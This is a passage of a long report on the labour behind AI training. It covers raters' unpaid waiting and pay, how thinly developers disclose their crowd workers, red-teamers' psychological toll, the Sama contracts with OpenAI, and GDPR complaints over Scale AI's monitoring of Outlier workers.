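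Fairwork also scored 16 platforms. It found evidence that seven had systems to make sure workers were paid for all the work they completed, and that four met its minimum-wage standard. A platform that failed might still have paid properly, because Fairwork awarded points only where it found evidence. Two changes show that platforms can reduce unpaid time. Remotasks began paying for the time workers spend loading and reviewing tasks before they annotate, and Appen reduced its unpaid assessments.

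Reports from poorer countries describe worse problems. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a 2025 survey by the labour rights group Equidem of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, some of whom reported forced unpaid overtime and companies withholding their pay. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, an account of an online discussion, the former annotator Joan Kinyua said that Kenyan workers could work very long days and be paid nothing if their work failed a quality check. Ephantus Kanyugi, the labeller who outlined wounds in crime-scene images, described working 18 to 20 hours a day, six days a week, for $10 or $20, which is less than 20 cents an hour at best. This is one man's account, and such weeks may be unusual, but the pay would still be poor after any plausible correction.

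Monthly income can also give a misleading picture of hourly pay. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond (2026) reports that respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, about 40% of the national minimum wage of $147, and that three-quarters of them depended on platforms to pay their bills. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so they earned roughly $1.10 an hour, compared with about 85 cents for someone working 40 hours a week on the minimum wage. If the 12.3 hours include searching and waiting, these workers' main problem may be too little work rather than a low hourly rate. If they exclude it, the real hourly rate is lower.

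### American raters in 2025

The best recent figures on waiting come from an American survey reported in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA tried out the questions for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then found respondents through social media and worker networks. One stated goal of the survey was to support organisations that build "worker power". Raters with a grievance had more reason to answer, so the percentages may not hold for American raters in general. The survey was also open to content moderators, and some respondents were technical writers.

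Respondents reported median pay of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Sixty-six per cent spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available.

A simple calculation shows what waiting could cost. Twenty-nine hours at $15 comes to $435 a week. If the rater also waits without pay, the same $435 has to cover more hours:

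| Unpaid waiting per week | Total hours | Real hourly rate | Share of time unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | $15.00 | 0% |
| 3 hours | 32 | $13.59 | 9% |
| 8 hours | 37 | $11.76 | 22% |

This is an illustration, not a finding about a typical rater. It combines separate medians for pay and hours with two waiting times from the survey, and perhaps no respondent had this exact week. The survey does not show whether the people who waited longest were the ones who were not paid for waiting. The table covers only waiting, but 53 per cent of respondents said they were not paid for qualification tests.

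The survey asked whether people had ever worked out their real hourly pay, counting time spent waiting. Only 22 had. Of these, 73 per cent believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspected they were underpaid were probably the most likely to work it out.

### Employees, platform workers and specialists

An hourly wage gives raters some protection from unpaid time. In the American survey, only 10 per cent of full-time employees had trained without pay, compared with 56 per cent of independent contractors. Median pay was almost the same, at $21.00 an hour for employees and $20.50 for contractors, so contractors probably earned less per hour once training was included. However, the contractors' median is based on only 21 people.

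Part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60. Their hours may depend on company rules as much as on the supply of tasks. NPR (2023) reported that raters who worked on Google's products through Appen could not work more than 29 hours a week and so did not qualify for benefits such as health care and sick leave. The median in the union's survey was also 29 hours, though that may be a coincidence.

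Raters on an hourly wage can also end up being paid by the task. One rater at the outsourcing company Telus had to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules. The system allowed five minutes per video, even though a video might last three hours, and according to the rater, anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At $14 an hour, near the top of what another Telus rater said the company paid, the rater earns $1.17 for the task, however long it takes. A rater who needs more than five minutes must either work the extra time unpaid or hurry and risk a wrong answer.

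On platforms that pay by the task, workers bear nearly all of the risk. A former Outlier worker described red-teaming assignments that paid nothing unless the worker got the AI model to misbehave within two hours. This is a strange way to pay for safety testing, because two hours of failed attacks also provide evidence about the model.

Specialists lose more money per unpaid hour because their rates are higher. Suppose an expert on $60 an hour spends four unpaid hours on tests and instructions. If the project then provides 40 hours of paid work, she earns about $55 for each hour she works. If the client cancels after ten paid hours, she earns about $43. This is a realistic danger, since Katya's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she started.

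People who try data work and soon give up have the fewest paid hours to set against the time they spent qualifying. Claartje ter Hoeven, whose team interviewed more than 5,000 data workers in 27 EU countries, told the WageIndicator event that most did the work for a while and then left, some kept it as a second job, and very few tried to live on it.

Appealing can also waste time, even for an expert. A business specialist at Outlier said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down an answer. Managers often advised workers in such cases to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. The advice may have been sensible, since an appeal took effort and might fail, but it left the expert to make up for the reviewer's mistake.

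### Hours that governments miss

Official labour statistics do not yet provide a usable count of raters or their unpaid hours. The union and TechEquity found too little public data to count the workforce, so they used estimates for individual contractors to arrive at "likely tens of thousands" of people training the leading companies' models. Fairwork cites a similarly imprecise World Bank estimate of 154 million to 435 million online workers of all kinds.

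A new statistical category would have to include people who call themselves search quality raters, AI trainers, content writers and internet safety evaluators. It would also have to include people who do this work in the evenings and give their day job as their occupation in surveys. Even then, a rater might not report two hours spent waiting for tasks as work.

In 2013, statisticians agreed internationally to measure unpaid work, such as housework, in official labour surveys. Toxtli and colleagues hope data on crowd workers' unpaid time could likewise influence policy. A survey could ask separately about hours spent on paid tasks and hours spent searching, testing or waiting. Because people remember such time poorly, it would help to check some of their answers against software logs.

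The law has also begun to recognise platform work without settling which hours count. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted its first treaty on the subject by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), who had advised the workers' side in the negotiations, lists unpaid waiting time among the features of platform work that can endanger health.

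The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires states to ensure that platform workers receive, in full and on time, whatever the law or their contract entitles them to. This does not help a rater whose contract offers nothing for waiting. States must guarantee the minimum wage to workers in an employment relationship, but need only consider extending it to others. Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues had asked, in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, for a definition of paid time that included training, waiting and preparation, but the adopted text has no such definition.

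### How much of this is shadow work

Illich's "shadow work" covers only unpaid work, so it excludes a rater's paid hours, even at $2 an hour. Searching for tasks and taking unpaid tests do count, because the rater cannot earn anything without them, just as Illich's modern cook has to carry her eggs home before she can fry them.

Waiting is harder to classify, because someone with an empty queue is not visibly doing anything. But a company benefits from having people ready, because it can start a project at short notice. Star and Strauss noted that a household may pay a servant just to be available. Many rating companies get that availability free, so unpaid waiting probably fits Illich's category too.

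Rejected and expired tasks are different because the rater did the work for a stated price and was not paid. That is closer to an unpaid bill than to housework. Salim Wagner and colleagues wanted reviews of rejected tasks to consider who owns the output. If a client refuses to pay for a label but keeps it, the client gets for free what was offered as ordinary paid work.

The third of working time that Toxtli and colleagues measured includes expired tasks, so shadow work accounts for somewhat less than that. Illich's idea of shadow work fits the chatbot users whom Williams and Miceli describe better than it fits raters, because none of those users' time is paid.

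## What AI developers disclose about raters and red-teamers

Governments do not count raters, so anyone who wants to know who trained a chatbot depends heavily on what its developer publishes. In 2022 OpenAI published a good deal about the people who trained InstructGPT, but the leading developers' 2026 documents contain much less.

### OpenAI's labellers in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues hired their 40 or so contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test with four parts:

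- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers checked how often they agreed with the flags.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

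OpenAI looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third. It wanted a team that could recognise many kinds of offensive speech, but it could not legally choose contractors by their demographics, so it added the fourth part. The researchers admit that the final choice was subjective.

OpenAI therefore chose people partly because they already agreed with its researchers. These contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, compared with 77 per cent in a second group hired without a screening test. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

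The paper also reproduces long excerpts from the instructions. In the final evaluation, labellers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could still choose a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not something like medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. A screenshot of the labelling software shows a timer in the corner.

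Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Three-quarters were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent. *Decoding Alignment* misreads the survey when it describes the labellers as 53 per cent based in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States. The 53 per cent is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the 17 per cent is the share with American nationality. Ouyang and colleagues say of the labellers' location only that most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

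Seventeen of the 19 also agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. That is encouraging, but about half the team did not answer, and the paper gives no pay rate by which to judge the result. It does thank 39 labellers by name.

OpenAI had a scientific reason to publish most of this. InstructGPT had learnt the preferences of particular people, so readers needed to know who they were. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that those preferences depended partly on the labellers' instructions and on their being paid. OpenAI researchers had taken a similar view in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They published a survey of 21 labellers because they thought the people a model affects should be represented among those who train it. The labellers were more likely to be white and American.

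The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to later models, which far more people use. Yet *Decoding Alignment* found no further information of this kind from OpenAI for GPT-4 or later work.

### The documents of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages. Its section on "crowd workers" is two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic says it uses data work platforms to engage people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In the second, it promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces and that follow its "crowd worker wellness standards", which are in its procurement contracts. The section does not define fair pay or reproduce the standards.

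The same card has 27 pages on the model's welfare, including interviews with the model about its circumstances, so lack of space can hardly explain why raters get only two sentences. The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic cares more about Claude than about its raters, since the card is a document about Claude.

The paragraph on workers seems to be standard text. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 has a section under the same heading. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the next pair of models in November and found no meaningful differences between its introductory section and earlier ones.

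OpenAI's disclosure is equally short. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is a seven-page form OpenAI completed for the European Union. Under "other sources of data", OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of real office work. The form names OpenAI's web crawler (GPTBot) and three AI models that generated synthetic training data (GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4), but it doesn't name any vendors.

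| | InstructGPT paper, March 2022 | OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic's section on crowd workers, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 40 | Not given | Not given |
| Location | Mostly the United States and Southeast Asia | Not given | Not given |
| Pay | No rate, but a survey on fairness | Not given | "Fair and ethical", no rate |
| Who supplied them | Upwork and Scale AI | Unnamed vendors | Unnamed platforms |
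| Instructions | Long excerpts | None | None |

The comparison is a little unfair to the newer documents. The InstructGPT paper explained a research method, and its labellers were a small team who could talk to the researchers directly. A developer that now buys data from several vendors may not know where all the raters live or what they earn.

A developer may still know how many of these workers there are. Anthropic gave a figure of roughly 50,000 people in its August 2026 risk report to measure a security problem, but left it out of the section about the workers.

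Outsiders such as SOMO and NPR have identified some of the contractors that supply raters to Google and Meta. An index that scores developers on their openness is a useful guide to what the two companies disclose themselves.

### Scoring the developers

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that build large general-purpose models. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information that it discloses adequately.

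The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, assessed ten developers. A company received one point if it disclosed the wages it paid for data labour. The average score was 37, and every company was opaque about data labour, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to report on themselves and allowed them to include information they had never published. Fourteen submitted reports, and the average score rose to 58. Data labour was one of three areas in which companies revealed the most, but Wan and colleagues explain that several companies had clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. A company can improve its score that way without revealing anything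 about working conditions. Bommasani and colleagues still listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers remained opaque.

In the 2025 edition the average fell 17 points, to about 41. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a decline in transparency, and some companies did stop publishing things they had disclosed before. But the test had also become harder. Of the 100 criteria, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much information companies withdrew.

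The criteria for data labour changed too. They no longer have a section of their own, and three now deal with data that people create for a model:

1. What are the five largest sources of such data?
2. What instructions did the developer give for creating it?
3. How are the workers paid, where are they, and what protections do they have?

These questions are sensible, but the third combines pay, location and protection in one point, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell which of the three a company did not disclose.

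The three questions belong to a group of 34 about the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power. The median company earned six of the 34 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The only point that a large majority of companies earned was for naming the provider of their computing power, which is easy to disclose.

Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's from public documents. Google's total score fell six points from the year before, and Meta's fell 29, about half its previous score. All four companies finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

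IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can do much better. The highest scores that companies earned in the Index's three parts add up to 95, so IBM must have earned the highest score in each part and met all 34 criteria on resources, including the three on human-made data. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies generally scored well, perhaps because their customers ask more questions before they buy. IBM may also have had less to disclose than a company with tens of thousands of raters.

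A developer can now earn a point by admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. Wan and colleagues had energy use at cloud providers in mind, but the rule could matter a lot for work that passes through intermediaries, since it would also apply to a developer that does not know what its contractor pays workers. The point would be easy to earn, but a union would at least learn whom to ask.

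### Laws about data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement mainly serves people whose existing work or personal information may have gone into a model, especially copyright holders. The form that OpenAI completed reflects this, with fields for the crawler's name, the period of data collection, the types of website visited and the steps taken to respect publishers who opt out.

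The form has no field for the number of people who labelled or rated data, or for their location, employer or pay. Paid human work falls under "other sources", where the developer writes a short description in its own words. OpenAI's two sentences seem to be roughly the kind of answer the form is designed for.

Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators, showing where their data came from and how they selected it. For the most powerful models, the documentation must also describe adversarial testing. The EU's AI Office can request it, but the public has no general right to see it, and the Act does not require it to cover the testers' pay or health.

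California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used, including where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe the types of label but doesn't have to mention the people who attached them.

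Both laws treat a label or a rating as a property of the data. A state that relies on these documents will see a finished product but have no indicator of the hours people worked to make it or the conditions they worked in.

### Named institutes and unnamed testers

Developers give more credit to outsiders that are institutions. In its September card, Anthropic thanks all its external testers, names METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do without human help, and includes a separate section on METR's work. Mowshowitz's review of the November card has separate headings for tests by METR and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

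The September card's section on crowd workers describes the work of people who attack models through data work platforms in two words, "adversarial testing". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, refers to a programme of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" (a jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety rules). OpenAI's shorter safety overview mentions "adversarial human red-teaming". Such phrases alone do not show whether a research institute or a contractor paid by the task did the testing.

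The difference is partly justified, because an institute's name helps readers judge a safety test. They can look up its record and consider how independent it is of the developer. The institute may also publish its own findings and disagree with the developer. Hardly any reader would trust a test more for knowing that a particular freelancer in Manila had worked on it. The Transparency Index reinforces the habit of naming institutes by giving points for disclosing which outside organisations tested a model.

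But a description of the contractors as a group would help readers judge the test. A test by 20 people who speak one language is weaker evidence than a test by 2,000 people who speak 30 languages between them, even if both find the same number of faults. It also matters whether the testers had two hours, like the Outlier worker who earned nothing without a successful attack, or a week. A developer could report all this without naming anybody.

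### The effect on red-teamers

Red-teamers can spend the day with violent, sexual or hateful material, much of which they prompted the AI system to produce. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), Gillespie and colleagues noted that little empirical research existed on how this affects people, so they reasoned from other jobs. Some content moderators, who remove disturbing posts from social media, have developed post-traumatic stress disorder or secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma. Such symptoms can continue long after the job ends.

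The comparison between moderators and red-teamers is reasonable, but a moderator judges what somebody else has posted, while a red-teamer has to think as a malicious user would and invent the request. This takes what Gillespie and colleagues call "an antagonistic imagination". Deliberately imagining harm may plausibly be distressing in a way that looking at it is not, but evidence from moderators can't show whether it is.

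In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues compare red-teaming with other professions that involve similarly demanding interactions, and adapt some of those professions' safeguards. They recommend that employers present the work as part of a larger mission to protect the public. They also recommend less precarious employment and "de-roling" after a session, in which red-teamers deliberately step out of the part they have been playing, as an actor might.

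These proposals rest on analogy, and Pendse and colleagues call for empirical research. The recommendation about employment is the most expensive, but it also looks the most important for contractors, because someone who may lose the project next week has good reason to hide that she is struggling. Giving workers a sense of mission costs an employer almost nothing and could help, but it could also lead them to accept bad conditions, much as the hope of an engineering career did for annotators in India.

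More direct evidence comes from *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming practices for generative AI. Red-teamers told the researchers that their organisations did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. Most companies offered no formal support, so colleagues looked after one another or kept quiet. One participant said the company might give some guidance in meetings, but staff were responsible for their own mental health. Some red-teamers felt guilty about adding to the harm their colleagues suffered. The toll was heaviest for people who worked with images and video, particularly those who had to label graphic or pornographic material for training.

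At one workplace, a manager said that testing against AI-generated pornography could damage the physical health of male red-teamers. According to a participant, women gradually took over all of this work. The manager responded to a possible harm to men by moving the work to women, so more awareness of that risk would not have protected the women.

A qualitative study like this cannot measure how many red-teamers become ill or how many companies neglect them, but it shows why a general promise of wellness is hard to assess. Anthropic's standards may be excellent, but a reader of its card cannot tell whether they include counselling, a limit on hours with disturbing material, or the right to refuse an assignment without losing pay.

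### Reasons for silence

Developers have several legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private, and each covers less than their present silence.

Security is a good reason to withhold successful attacks, and sometimes the names of the people who carried them out. A chemist who has tested whether a model can help with weapons may not want strangers to know it. But an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the average pay of raters in Kenya or the number of counselling sessions available to red-teamers. The headcount cannot be very sensitive either, since Anthropic has published one.

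Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing raters' names than to publishing statistics about them, although statistics about small groups can also reveal individuals' answers. The InstructGPT paper names 39 labellers in its acknowledgements and reports a survey, meant to be anonymous, in which several nationalities had only one respondent, so a reader might guess how some labellers identified themselves. A developer with thousands of raters could avoid this by combining small groups.

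Commercial secrecy is probably the main reason developers withhold information about raters. Instructions and rubrics are expensive to write, and a competitor could copy them or approach the same contractor for the same experts. These are ordinary business interests, and they justify keeping a current rubric private. They also give developers a reason to hide rates of pay, but this directly disadvantages raters, who cannot compare offers.

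A red-teamer may ask to be left out of the acknowledgements because she does not want her family to know what she writes all day. She has chosen her invisibility, which makes it the good kind in Star and Strauss's sense. Being left out hurts a colleague who wants to show the work to her next employer, and it hurts her more if a confidentiality agreement forbids her to mention it. Developers could let each red-teamer choose whether to be named.

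Individual raters have no similar interest in hiding the total number of raters or the support available to them. A company could publish this information, along with a range of hourly pay for each country, without identifying anyone or revealing a rubric.

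## What intermediaries hide and what they watch

A developer that publishes nothing about raters' pay may not know what they earn. It buys judgements from another firm, which decides whom to hire, what to pay them and how closely to watch them.

### What each party sees

Suppose a developer wants lawyers to compare 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. It sends a contractor the instructions, and the two firms agree on a price, a quality target and a delivery date. The contractor splits the order into tasks, gives the project a code name and offers it to lawyers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The lawyers see the instructions, their own rate of pay and a queue of work. When they finish, the contractor checks their comparisons, throws some out and delivers the rest with a quality score and an invoice.

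Using a contractor hides information from both the developer and the workers. The developer doesn't see wages because the contractor quotes one price that covers everything. The workers see neither that price nor the developer's name, so they can't tell what share of the money reaches them. Only the contractor can compare the price with the wages. This can happen without any deception, just as a company that hires a caterer doesn't expect to see the waiters' payslips.

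The confidentiality agreement has the ordinary purpose of protecting the developer from competitors, who could learn a lot from the questions it asks about an unreleased model. But a broad agreement can also stop workers from describing their working conditions, even to a therapist. Some workers have little in writing besides this agreement. GIZ reports that many data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa lack written terms of employment.

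### What SOMO could find out

Contracts between developers and their suppliers are rarely public. For a March 2026 SOMO study, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva pieced together who supplies whom from news reports, union statements and companies' own publications. Silva examined no contracts and inferred the "terms" in the title from how the companies behave.

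Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 firms for data work. Amazon appeared to have 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The suppliers have far fewer customers to choose from, and a single client can provide 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue. Such a client can indirectly push wages down by asking the supplier for a lower price. The outsourcing company Telus names this kind of pressure as a business risk.

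In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it wanted to be more efficient. Google had provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and the raters on its project had been training the model now called Gemini. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and shed at least 100 of its own employees. Silva could not establish how many of Appen's "independent contributors" lost work. A company has to record a redundancy, but it can stop sending tasks to a freelancer without telling anyone. American raters on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour the year before, though the study does not show that Google left because of it.

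Contractors also learn a good deal about their clients. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it was buying 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google said it would stop using Scale, reportedly to keep its strategy and data from Meta. Google had provided around a fifth of Scale's income. A month later Scale announced it was cutting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected contributors' earnings or opportunities.

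Silva reports that Amazon's cloud business, which recommends labelling companies to its customers, screens those companies for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no indication that it checks how the companies treat those employees. Amazon replied that its standards require every supplier to provide safe conditions and treat workers with dignity. The screening still shows that a large buyer can check an intermediary's internal practices when it cares about them.

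Microsoft commissioned or carried out a human rights assessment of its AI supply chain, which identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers. After the assessment, Microsoft knew about these risks, though it may not have known what a particular supplier paid.

Silva had less evidence about conditions at the 30 suppliers. Fairwork had assessed only four of them, too few to describe the rest, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Appen told SOMO that it had since raised its rates to at least the local minimum wage, while Scale called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective".

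### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

One set of contracts did reach the press. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on hundreds of pages of documents from OpenAI and the outsourcing company Sama, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers.

OpenAI wanted software that could recognise violent, hateful and sexually abusive text, to filter ChatGPT's answers and clean the training data of later models. The software had to learn from labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, to label. Some of the passages described child abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. Sama put around three dozen people on the work, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and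 violence.

OpenAI agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. Most of the labellers were junior "agents" with a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. With commission for speed and accuracy, an agent took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The quality analysts who checked the labels could earn up to $2. Sama disputed much of this:

| | Workers and documents, as reported by Perrigo | Sama's statement |
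|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| OpenAI's price as a multiple of take-home pay | About 6 to 9 | About 3 to 9 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; for some, only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74, so its higher figure may not reflect the pay of the people who did most of the labelling.

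Not all of the gap between price and pay was profit. Sama said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, analysts and team leaders, and the workers' figures are net of tax. But even by Sama's own numbers, at least $8.76 of every $12.50 was not paid to labellers. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much of that was cost and how much was profit.

The two sides were fairly close on monthly pay. Sama told Quartz, in a statement quoted by the technology site BigDATAwire, that it paid between $210 and $323 a month. An agent's salary and bonus came to about $240, within that range. They mainly disagreed about what it was fair to compare that pay with, which better information about the wage would not settle. Sama said its pay was more than double the Kenyan minimum wage. Perrigo pointed out that Kenya has no universal minimum and that a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to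 $1.52 an hour.

OpenAI seems to have relied largely on assurances for its knowledge of conditions in the office. It told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse any task without penalty and would see only a limited amount of explicit material. But all four interviewees said that pressure to produce left little time for counselling, and one had recurring visions after reading a particular passage. If their experience was typical, the protections OpenAI paid for barely worked, and a report on accuracy would not have revealed this.

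The workers were not entirely cut off from the client, though. One labeller, unsure how to classify a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, asked OpenAI's researchers. Perrigo found the question in a document but found no answer to it.

Sama itself did not always know everything about the work it took on. In February 2022 it began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some belonged to a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that the staff who dealt with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper channels. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images in the child sexual abuse category and had not opened them. Sama ended the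 pilot and cancelled its other work for OpenAI eight months early.

An intermediary firm can see both the client and the workers, but the staff who know what the client wants may be in a different department from those who know what the workers are doing.

### Monitoring on Outlier

Sama's labellers worked in an office with team leaders. People on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, work at home and are monitored mostly by software.

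On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Each complaint concerns one freelance worker on Outlier, which has more than 900,000 of them according to noyb's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, according to Rijo (2026) in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. noyb therefore complained separately in France, Italy and the Netherlands, and twice in Austria.

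The complaints make the same three allegations:

- Tracking. Outlier's pages pass information about workers to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting, mentions up to 19 trackers and records of keystrokes and mouse movements taken every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the records could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session.
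- Biometric checks. Workers have to send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company, Persona, and then do it again without being told why.
- Unanswered requests. People in the EU can ask a company for the data it holds on them. The group says that Scale never replied to workers who did.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and keep payments accurate. It also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator had ruled by early November.

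*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Scale describes some of the monitoring in its own documents. In a notice dated 19 August 2026, Scale says that on certain projects it captures an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, and sometimes video. These images can include private notifications and other open tabs. If software detects a violation, Scale may suspend the account or withhold payment, in severe cases based on a single image. Scale also says in its privacy policy that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

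Scale argues that workers agree, but in its August notice it says that it does not rely on their consent as the legal basis for screen monitoring. It relies instead on "legitimate interests", a ground under the GDPR that requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people affected. Workers can refuse monitoring, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale probably chose this ground because consent given under threat of losing the work would be hard to defend as free.

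Scale has a fraud problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, where sellers advertise with screenshots from Outlier. A client that has paid for a French chemist's opinion has good reason to want proof that a French chemist gave it. This could justify checking a worker's face, perhaps more than once. The alleged practice of telling an advertising network which page she has open seems much harder to justify this way.

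Close monitoring can also miss work. In the post *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes joining an unnamed AI training platform in late 2025. Compulsory software gave each worker a productivity score based on mouse movement, and anyone who fell below 65 per cent risked restricted access to tasks. Salomons accepted the need to track time but found that the software counted reading a long passage as idleness. Salomons therefore pushed the mouse slowly around the desk while reading, and eventually avoided tasks with long texts or videos.

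This is one blogger's experience, but the fault is recognisable from Star and Strauss. The platform had chosen a poor indicator of work, so someone sitting still to think looked as unoccupied as the bedridden nun. It presumably also lost some of its more careful readers to easier tasks.

Developers also monitor their own staff. OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes software that Meta uses to collect detailed records of its employees' behaviour for training AI agents. Removing intermediaries would therefore not end surveillance.

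### Whether high pay ends invisibility

The newer marketplaces sell expertise. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes general marketplaces, such as Mechanical Turk, from platforms that deal only in data for AI, such as Scale and Surge AI. Mercor belongs in the second group.

Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan labeller, told the news agency AFP (2025), "We're like ghosts. No one knows that we exist". She was paid at most 25 US cents a task, while AFP reported that much higher pay was the norm in America and Europe.

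A developer that pays for a lawyer's rubric knows that it is buying a lawyer's judgement. In this respect high pay does reflect recognition, and Fuentes gets very little recognition. But a specialist may know no more about the client than Fuentes does. Mercor recruited Katya for her skill and required her to let it monitor her computer, but it told her almost nothing, and she never learnt whose model she was training.

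Highly educated data workers are monitored too. Bech-Nielsen (2026), in *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* ("Zuckerberg's golden boy monitors European IT workers"), reports on research that found Scale watching them closely. A high advertised rate also doesn't guarantee a high income. Ciraolo (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and monitored"), describes a report accusing Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them.

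The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* is based on interviews with Outlier workers in Britain, the United States and Australia. Many were also journalists, graduate students, teachers or librarians. They took the work because they needed money, and one said that "a lot of us were really desperate". Most believed that they were training their own replacements, and one artist felt ashamed of helping to automate a career they still hoped to have. The artist would still have felt that shame if customers had known how skilled the workers were.

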